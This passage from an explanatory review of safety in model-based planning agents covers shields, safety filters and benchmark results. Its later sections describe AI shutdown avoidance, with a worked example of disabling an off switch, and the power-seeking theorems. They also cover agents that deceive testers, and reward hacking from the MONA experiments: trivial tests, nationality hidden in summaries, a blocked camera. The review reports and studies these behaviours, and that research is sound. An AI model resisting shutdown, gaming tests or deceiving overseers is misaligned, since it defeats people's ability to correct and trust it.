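The standard shield kept pushing the agent back from the first gate, so the policy never learned to get through. DMPS steered the agent through, and the policy learned from these examples. DMPS had a smaller advantage with a two-wheeled agent among moving obstacles, where it still overrode the policy 105 times per episode, compared with 145 for the standard shield.

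A Lagrangian version of PPO averaged between 2.9 and 11.8 violations per episode on the eight tasks with moving obstacles. Its return was negative on all eight because it learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

DMPS requires an exact model in which every action has one certain outcome. The model has to predict the obstacles as well as the agent, since a stopped robot isn't safe if something can hit it. Other researchers have extended the standard shield to environments with random outcomes, and Banerjee and colleagues expect the same could work for DMPS. With unoptimized code, planning took 0.4 seconds each time the shield stepped in, which is too slow for many robots.

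### Why a learned model may not support a guarantee

Most of the agents in earlier sections learn their models from data, so their predictions aren't guaranteed to be exact. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, notes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and argues that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. Demonstrating such a rate through testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or more than 30,000 years for a single machine.

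A constraint model with high average accuracy is still open to model exploitation, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose the model flags 99% of harmful plans and approves every safe one, and that 9,000 of 10,000 candidates are harmful. The planner discards 8,910 of the harmful plans and keeps the other 90, along with the 1,000 safe ones. If dangerous shortcuts earn more reward, the plan with the highest return will probably be one of those 90.

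Value-equivalent models like MuZero's can also leave out information that a safety check needs, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that when a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter has to treat them the same way, so it either allows the unsafe one or blocks the safe one. Also training the model to predict safety labels can help, but only with the kinds of harm that someone has labelled.

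All of these methods depend on that definition of harm. If the designer of a cleaning robot lists collisions but forgets chemical spills, the robot could still spill chemicals even with a perfect model and a flawless proof.

### Guarantees from measured errors

One way to handle the model's errors is to measure them and allow for them. Many filters estimate these errors from the disagreement between several models, which can miss errors that the models share. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car trained on a normal surface that then entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement stayed low, and existing filters let the car crash.

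Their own filter compares each prediction with what happens next:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation.
2. It uses recent distances to set a radius that should cover most errors.
3. It finds the lowest safety value within this radius of the next predicted state.
4. It overrides the proposed action if that value is at or below the threshold.

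When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, the radius expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With plausible settings (a 5% target for each of two error rates, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 time steps), the error stays within the radius on at least 88% of steps. This holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for a new episode that resembles those used for calibration. The error could still exceed the radius on up to 120 steps, and a single one may be enough for a crash. The theorem covers only errors in the latent state, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimated safety value is right. The assumption that the new episode resembles the old ones is also doubtful in the situations where the filter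 is most useful, such as on an unfamiliar slippery floor.

### Guarantees from a simpler worst-case model

The other response is to leave the learned model out of the proof. The planner can still use it to search for high-return plans, while the shield uses a much simpler model that engineers can check by hand. This simple model, or abstraction, only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. A plan that is safe in every case the abstraction allows is then also safe in reality. Some proposals for advanced AI divide the work the same way.

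In the braking example, engineers might know that the brakes respond within one step but not whether they respond at once. The shield can then add one step at the current speed to the stopping distance. A robot that keeps its speed of 3 would need 3 + 3 = 6 squares to stop, and it has 6 left, so the action is still safe. The proof now depends on the brakes' maximum delay, which engineers can measure, and errors in the learned model can only reduce the return.

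It is hard to find an abstraction that covers everything the environment might do but still lets the agent act. A shield whose model allowed pedestrians to move in any direction at any speed would never let a car leave its parking space. Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with REVEL, a method that learns verified policies from a worst-case model of the environment. They ran REVEL only on the five tasks without moving objects, because such a model is hard to write for the others. Even a good abstraction has to start from the correct current state, which a robot that relies on a camera usually estimates with a neural network.

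## Experiments on constrained planners

Experiments on constrained planners measure the harm done when the agent acts, usually in a simulator. The results depend heavily on which harms the experimenters count.

### What counts as harm in Safety-Gymnasium

The main test bed is Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In its Goal tasks, a small robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal, plus 1 for reaching it, after which the goal moves. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The robot can drive into circular areas called hazards, but doing so incurs a safety cost. Some tasks add fragile vases, solid pillars or moving objects called gremlins, and touching any of these normally incurs a safety cost too.

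PointGoal1, the easier level for the simplest robot, has eight hazards with a radius of 0.2 metres in an area of 3 by 3 metres. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in an area of 4 by 4 metres.

Researchers score these tasks in different ways. Huang and colleagues report the average total safety cost per episode. Younger ends an episode at the first step with any safety cost and reports the violation rate, which is the share of episodes that end this way. Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1, and a robot enters a hazard in one episode out of ten and spends five steps there. Its average cost is 0.5, which sounds nearly harmless, but its violation rate is 10%.

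### SafeDreamer and near-zero cost

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested three variants of SafeDreamer:

- OSRP searches before every action and discards plans whose predicted safety cost is over budget.
- OSRP-Lag runs the same search but also subtracts a penalty for the estimated long-run cost.
- BSRP-Lag plans in the background. It trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with a similar penalty, then acts without searching.

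On five tasks with camera images, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also combines a world model with a safety penalty, and incurred 94.3% less safety cost. Part of the improvement may come from a better base agent, since SafeDreamer builds on the third version of Dreamer and LAMBDA builds on the first.

Huang and colleagues also ran model-free methods, such as PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, on two Goal tasks that supply sensor readings instead of images. These methods reduced their safety cost but earned less reward than SafeDreamer. The clearest numbers come from other simulators:

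| Task | Agent | Performance | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (road traffic) | SafeDreamer | 100% of drives completed | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with reward shaping | 72% of drives completed | 14.1 |
| Car Racing | SafeDreamer | Return of 763 | 0.04 |
| Car Racing | DreamerV3 | Return of 775 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | Return of 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | Return of 32.2 | 56.4 |

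All the SafeDreamer rows are for BSRP-Lag. DreamerV3 ignores safety cost, so the last four rows mainly show how much return the agent lost by accounting for it, which was under 2% in Car Racing and 21% in FormulaOne.

The SafeDreamer paper describes its results in Safety-Gymnasium as nearly zero-cost. That is an average over test episodes after training, so violations can still occur. In MetaDrive, each step off the road or in a collision adds 1 to the cost, so a cost of 2.2 means about two such steps per drive. The agent also has to run into hazards during training to learn their costs.

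On the image tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost budget at 2, which is strict compared with the customary 25. They didn't set it at zero because the cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe states, so the planner might then reject every plan. Low cost means little unless the reward is also reported, because a Safety-Gymnasium robot starts in a safe place and can avoid all cost by never moving.

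Two further results help explain what makes SafeDreamer safe. A planner with an exact simulator, a 15-step horizon and no estimate of later costs struggled to stay safe in a task with moving gremlins. The perfect model didn't make up for the short horizon, although this planner also drew fewer candidate plans than SafeDreamer. When the researchers stopped training SafeDreamer's world model to reconstruct its camera images, the safety cost did not fall. This supports the worry that a model trained for reward alone may leave out hazards, although SafeDreamer's model was still learning to predict safety cost directly.

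### An optimiser against plain sampling

In November 2026, Younger tested a planner that uses the safety constraint to direct its search. The agent learned entirely from recorded drives. Of the 3,442 drives on PointGoal2, only 329 ran their full length without a violation.

The planner starts from either the result of a small MPPI search, with six rounds of 512 sequences, or its own previous plan, whichever is better. It then adjusts this plan until every step satisfies the barrier condition, which limits how fast the robot may approach a hazard. The competing planners, MPPI and CEM, enforced the same condition by ranking plans that broke it below plans that didn't. To give them equal time, Younger let them draw 65,536 sequences per round.

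| Planner | Episodes ending in a violation |
|---|---|
| Optimiser with a sampled start | 21% |
| MPPI, equal time | 25% |
| CEM, equal time | 25% |
| Optimiser without a sampled start | 58% |

These figures come from 240 episodes per planner, with ten-step plans and safety margins of 0.1 to 0.5 metres. The lead over the sampling-based planners is within statistical error. The 95% interval for the difference from MPPI runs from 9 percentage points fewer violations to 1.5 points more.

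The table also covers only two of Younger's six ten-step world models, which differ in how sharply their predictions can change with their inputs. Across all six, the optimiser did 0.1 points better than MPPI and 0.7 points worse than CEM, so there is no good evidence here that it is safer than sampling.

The sampled start made a large difference on every model. The optimiser improves a plan by small changes, so it may never reach a good plan if it starts from a bad one.

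The optimiser did earn more with longer plans. Its return was 0.65 higher than MPPI's and 0.93 higher than CEM's at 20 steps, and 1.13 and 0.98 higher at 30 steps. But part of this lead comes from the samplers doing worse when they had more time. At 20 steps, CEM earned 2.58 with 512 sequences per round, more than the optimiser's 2.34, but its return works out at only 1.41 with the equal-time budget of about 95,000 sequences. Model exploitation could explain this fall, though each figure is based on 30 episodes.

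The optimiser was also slow, taking 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision for ten-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for longer ones.

### Warnings with no fallback

Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that the model had flagged as breaking the barrier condition. About 1 in 30 steps with a flagged plan was followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with about 1 in 2,000 steps with a plan that met the condition. The samplers' plans showed the same gap, so the learned barrier function accounts for it, not the optimiser.

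When the planners found no acceptable plan, they had no fallback and carried out a flagged one. Younger suggests adding a fallback controller as a next step. Across all six models, the optimiser had 12 violations without a warning in 720 episodes. If a fallback had prevented every violation that came with a warning, the violation rate would have dropped to 1.7%. This is a rough estimate, because a robot with a fallback would end up in different places.

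However, false alarms would be so frequent that a robot that stopped at every flag might make little progress. About 29 of every 30 flagged steps were not followed by a violation within ten steps. Since up to ten flagged steps can precede the same violation, the planner flagged roughly 30 to 300 steps for each violation it warned of.

Flagging a step only when the optimiser finds no safe plan nearby might be more selective. The optimiser found none on between 0% and 26% of steps, depending on the task and the margin. But on PointGoal2 with a margin of 0.5 metres, where this was most common, the trigger would have removed at most a third of the flags. Nobody has yet shown that it catches most of the violations.

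The fallback also has to work from wherever the robot is when the warning comes. Hazards in these tasks don't move, so a robot that stops in time is safe. A warning ten steps ahead may come too late for a heavy robot moving fast, and stopping may not help if the obstacle is a moving car. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding addresses the stopping-distance problem by checking before each action that its backup policy could still bring the robot to a safe stop.

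### How large a safety margin

Younger also varied the safety margin, the distance that the planner tries to keep from every hazard. These are the optimiser's results with a sampled start:

| Task | Margin | Violation rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0 m | 57% | – |
| PointGoal1 | 0.1 m | – | 1.9 (highest) |
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 m | 7% | 0.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 0 m | 37% | – |
| PointGoal2 | 0.1 or 0.2 m | 13% | – |
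| PointGoal2 | 0.5 m | 43% | Negative |

With no margin, a small error in the predicted distance can put the robot inside a hazard. On PointGoal1, a margin of half a metre prevented most violations but reduced the robot's return to about a third of its best value. Each rate comes from 30 episodes, so the 7% rate represents two violations, and the true rate could be between about 2% and 21%.

On PointGoal2 the largest margin performed worse than no margin, probably because it left the agent almost no free space. A hazard with a radius of 0.2 metres and a margin of 0.5 metres excludes a circle of about 1.5 square metres. On PointGoal1 the eight circles add up to 12 square metres, but the objects lie in an area of 9 square metres, so free space remains only because the circles overlap and extend past the edges. On PointGoal2 the excluded regions around the hazards and vases add up to 35 square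 metres, in an area of 16.

When a robot is already inside several of these circles, the condition gives it little useful guidance. At this margin, the optimiser found no safe plan nearby on 26% of steps. A designer therefore can't rely on a very large margin to make the robot safer. On five of the six models, violations were lowest at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres.

### Robot policies trained on imagined collisions

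These experiments used simple robots in simulated arenas. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies similar ideas to a vision-language-action model, a large network that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. SafeDojo plans in the background, so the finished policy acts without search.

In SafeDojo, the policy proposes 16 action sequences for each training situation, and a video model predicts the resulting camera images. One network scores these images for progress on the task. Another uses the video model's internal state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. A sequence's safety cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and a Lagrangian penalty keeps this cost near a budget of 0.2.

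The paper compares SafeDojo with several alternatives that start from the same policy. SafeVLA trains with a safety penalty but no world model. AEGIS is a safety filter that uses the geometry of the scene to correct the policy's actions as the policy runs. The table gives results on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the object to be moved. The last column averages the paper's per-task results.

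| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision | All episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo was best at finishing tasks safely, the paper's main measure, but the arm still hit something in more than a quarter of its episodes. AEGIS was best at avoiding collisions, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the task. Which one is better depends on what a collision would damage.

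When the obstacle stood further along the arm's path, in positions the policies had not trained on, SafeDojo completed 49.6% of tasks safely and SafeVLA 49.5%. If each task had 50 episodes, as the reported percentages suggest, the difference is one episode out of 800.

In 50 trials across five tasks on real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 38, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without contact. WoVR, which trains in a world model without a safety cost, completed 33 but touched the obstacle in 22 of those. Training in a world model thus seems to help the arm complete the task, while the safety cost keeps it away from the obstacle. The exact rates are uncertain because each task had only ten trials.

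The method is sensitive to its settings. On one simulated task, the safe completion rate was 38% when the penalty's initial weight was 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The final policy's predicted safety cost was 0.101, half the budget, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish that the policy meets a safety constraint in use.

AEGIS needs an accurate geometric description of the scene and a calibrated camera. Learned filters such as Cao and Bansal's need neither, because they estimate danger from a world model's latent state. *SafeDojo* doesn't compare AEGIS with a learned filter, so it is unclear whether one would block fewer useful movements.

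### Learning from people what is unsafe

Safety-Gymnasium supplies a safety cost at every step, but no such signal is available on a real street. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on people to judge safety, in a simulation where a racing car should stay off the grass.

A person first drives the car inside a learned world model for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. The person then watches pairs of short clips from these drives and marks each clip as safe or unsafe. If only one is safe, it gets a preference label of 1. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one, which gets 0.75. A network learns rewards that reproduce these labels through

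P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. A label of 0.75 asks for a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap gives exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

The resulting reward function includes safety, and there is no separate safety cost. The planner samples action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, so it could still cross the grass if the predicted reward elsewhere were high enough.

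After 500 comparisons, which took just over an hour, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also earned less reward, because it slowed down for bends. When a second person answered the questions, the car never touched the grass in ten test drives. This is weak evidence, though, because a car that touched the grass in a quarter of its drives would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten clean ones.

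Mistakes in the answers mattered most for pairs that included an unsafe clip. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the car still worked with up to about 10% of the answers falsified, but failed beyond 15%. The two people disagreed on only about 2% of these pairs, excluding unclear ones.

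When there are several dangers, people also have to decide which matters most. In a version with potholes, giving potholes more weight than grass made the car swerve onto the grass to avoid potholes. In a version that also had other cars, giving collisions less weight led to more pothole hits as well, because collisions often knocked the car into a pothole.

All three learned safety signals depended on examples of harm. Younger used recorded drives that ended in hazards, and SafeDojo's training set included 750 simulated collisions for every group of four tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives in the original simulator, some deliberately unsafe, before training their world model. They suggest that a real project could stage mild accidents, such as a car nudging a foam barrier. That works for collisions, but a mild version of a chemical spill or a fall from a cliff is much harder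 to stage.

### How much evidence comes from real operation

In their 2026 review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues sort evidence into four levels, which cover the model's predictions, the plans chosen with them, the resulting behaviour, and sustained operation. Evidence at the last level includes how often people have to step in, how quickly the system recovers, and whether it stays safe after an update or when a sensor degrades.

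By this scheme, SafeDreamer's and Younger's results reach the level of behaviour in simulation, and SafeDojo's 50 trials reach it on real robot arms. None of these experiments provides evidence of sustained operation. The review covers 163 works from a search up to September 2026, and one limitation it lists is that few studies follow the whole chain from a prediction to its consequences.

The closest case among planning systems in industry is BCOOLER, which stayed within its limits about as well as the existing cooling controller over three months at each site. But a cooling plant changes slowly enough for operators to step in, so this record is weak evidence about a robot that has to avoid a person within a second.

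## Whether long planning horizons are themselves a hazard

Safety constraints limit how a planning agent pursues a high return, but some researchers think the pursuit itself is dangerous when the agent gives weight to the far future. Such an agent can gain from staying switched on and controlling resources, whatever its task. Others see explicit planning as the best route to safe AI, because people can check a plan before the agent carries it out.

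### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step while it is running, and its operator is about to switch it off. After that it would earn nothing. The robot could first disable the switch, which costs 20 but lets it earn 1 on every later step. Its return would then be

−20 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −20 + γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is −11, so the robot does better to accept shutdown. Raising γ to 0.99 makes it +79, and the robot then does better to disable the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and anything else that helps with many tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such aims convergent, because agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them.

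A discount factor near 1 can still cover a short time if the agent acts often. At γ = 0.99, the about 100 steps that matter take five seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second, but more than three months for an agent that makes one decision a day.

Shortening the search doesn't remove the incentive either. If TD-MPC2's learned value function predicted high returns from disabling the switch, its three-step search would be enough to select that action.

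### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put this argument into mathematical form. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s) is the return from s under the best policy for that reward function. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

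Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state, where it stays forever, or walk into a hall that leads to three rooms. It can stay in any room forever, but not in the hall. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one random draw. From the hall, the agent can pick the best room, so the hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

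Shutdown is the better choice only if the off state's reward is higher than

(1 − γ) × hall's reward + γ × best room's reward

The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal therefore works out at 0.5 + 0.25γ. The table also gives the chance when the hall leads to 99 rooms:

| Discount factor | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |
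| Approaching 1 | 75% | 99% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the hall with the off state, so the rooms make no difference. As γ rises, the rooms count for more, and more rooms make shutdown less likely to be the best choice.

The theorems don't require random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one of the four final states in the example has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, an agent that maximizes its average reward should enter the off state only if the off state has the 1. More generally, whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes the room best. So staying on is better in at least half of the arrangements where one option is better than the other.

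Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

The shutdown result covers agents that maximize average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. For γ just below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They also show that seeking power is not always optimal, using a small environment where the action leading to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Keeping options open can also be harmless, as when a robot avoids breaking a vase because it could not undo the damage.

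### From optimal policies to trained agents

A count of reward functions doesn't predict what an agent with a particular reward function will do. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and they can try to choose ones that don't favour harmful behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that such rewards may be hard to specify.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. A trained agent may never discover that it can disable its switch, or may have learned habits that stop it from trying. The paper states that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. On the website TurnTrout, Alexander Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommended a later paper instead.

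*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers "retargetable" decision-making, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent to a different outcome. If far more outcomes require the agent to stay on than to shut down, most settings will direct it to an outcome that requires staying on. The result can apply to agents that learn imperfectly, but it still only counts possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will use.

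In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The theorems do show that an agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without a human-like survival instinct, but experiments are needed to determine how strongly a given agent would act on that incentive.

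### A proposal to forbid some planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

Some researchers argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this. For example, an agent that expects to be shut down if it fails a test does best by behaving well until the test is over. If they are right, a clean test record is weak evidence of safety, and the usual practice of building a system and then testing it is inadequate.

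Regulators would also need a way to recognise these agents. The planning horizon in an agent's code is a poor guide because a value function can account for rewards far beyond it. Looking for a planner in the code is not enough either, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan without one built in.

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) raises the same concern about extreme risks but proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own. These are easier to observe than the agent's internal planning, but a rule based on them could restrict long, harmless routines, and a short sequence can still do serious damage.

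### The case for explicit planners

Yann LeCun thinks that planning can make AI safer. His design (LeCun, 2023) is a form of model predictive control in which separate guardrail terms penalize unwanted states anywhere along the predicted path. The planner can plan for either the average or the worst case.

LeCun (2024) wants systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour makes a network tend to behave well, but that tendency may fail in an unfamiliar situation. A guardrail applies to every plan the agent considers, including plans unlike anything in its training. Slides by LeCun (2026) keep the same basic design. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

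Guardrails of this kind penalize behavior without forbidding it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to provide a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

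This position is closer to that of Cohen and colleagues than it may seem. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers, which argue that ordinary testing is not enough for the most capable systems. A regulator could forbid long-term planning agents by default and exempt any whose developers supplied a convincing proof.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is intended to weaken the incentive itself. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some reward hacks take several steps, such as blocking a sensor and later exploiting the blind spot.

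MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing the actions that led to them, and trains each action to maximize only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

To give approval, the overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. The agent is trained as if γ were 0, so the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive, when choosing an action, to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

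They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward during training, but its code did better on tests it had never seen.

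In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score because the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

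The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box, so it can get more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

### How far the result extends

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the data released with MONA, without repeating the full training. Heath then replaced the original approval signal, which was computed from a policy known to behave correctly, with classifiers trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour.

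| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from a correct policy | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath's run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might produce more good behaviour or more cheating.

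Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps counted in training. As that number increased, the Camera Dropbox agent improved at the task but eventually began to block the camera. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do well. When blocking the camera required more boxes, a longer horizon was safe, but designers of a real system wouldn't know in advance how many steps a hack takes.

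An agent with a shorter planning horizon can earn a higher return. In one constructed task, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91, while one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. A short horizon also doesn't rule out long hacks, because an agent can take the first step of one by accident and then be close enough to the payoff to pursue it.

Agents trained with MONA generally earn less measured reward. In the coding task this loss was worth accepting because the measured reward was misleading. Where the reward is correct, MONA could prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players but proved to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could usually still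 detect and correct reward hacking.

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) questioned how much of the coding result came from MONA itself. A trivial test is still correct, so a grader that looked only at correctness would give it full marks. Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, replied that the language model used as the grader probably also favoured thorough tests, as a person would.

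Filan also raised an argument made by Richard Ngo in 2020. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer predicts that the book will be a bestseller but not that it will be propaganda. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score well under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it.

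### What the disagreement depends on

People who favour explicit planners have to assume that designers can specify the important harms in advance. A guardrail can forbid a robot to touch its off switch, but a planner that still gains from staying on may find another way, such as locking the operator out of the room. MONA doesn't need a list of harms, because the agent gets no approval for a strange preparatory step if the overseer sees no use for it. But the overseer still has to judge single steps well, and MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, for example, a model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test.

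A guarded planner needs an accurate world model, and the experiments on model exploitation give good reason to doubt that it will have one. With MONA, however, a more accurate forecast can make hacking worse. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, fixed model, the agent learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. Approval has to reflect whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, not just whether it will earn a high reward.

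The case for limiting horizons is much stronger if short-horizon agents can do the work that people want. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that they can fail completely. In its example, every reward lies one step beyond what the agent can see, and the agent's score for immediate actions favours the wrong choice. With a lookahead of 4 steps in a task of 101 steps, a far-sighted agent could collect 20 rewards and the short-sighted one would get none. Approval that favoured the right action from the start would solve this problem, but whoever gives the approval has to know which action is right.

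Lindner answered that people can often recognise a good research proposal they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so an agent trained on their approval could become better than they are. Filan suggested testing this in Go, by training a program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Filan also doubted that move 37 was out of reach for MONA, because experts who saw it on the board didn't dismiss it. Many surprising opening moves that Go programs discovered make sense to people after about ten moves of play, in a game that typically lasts 200.
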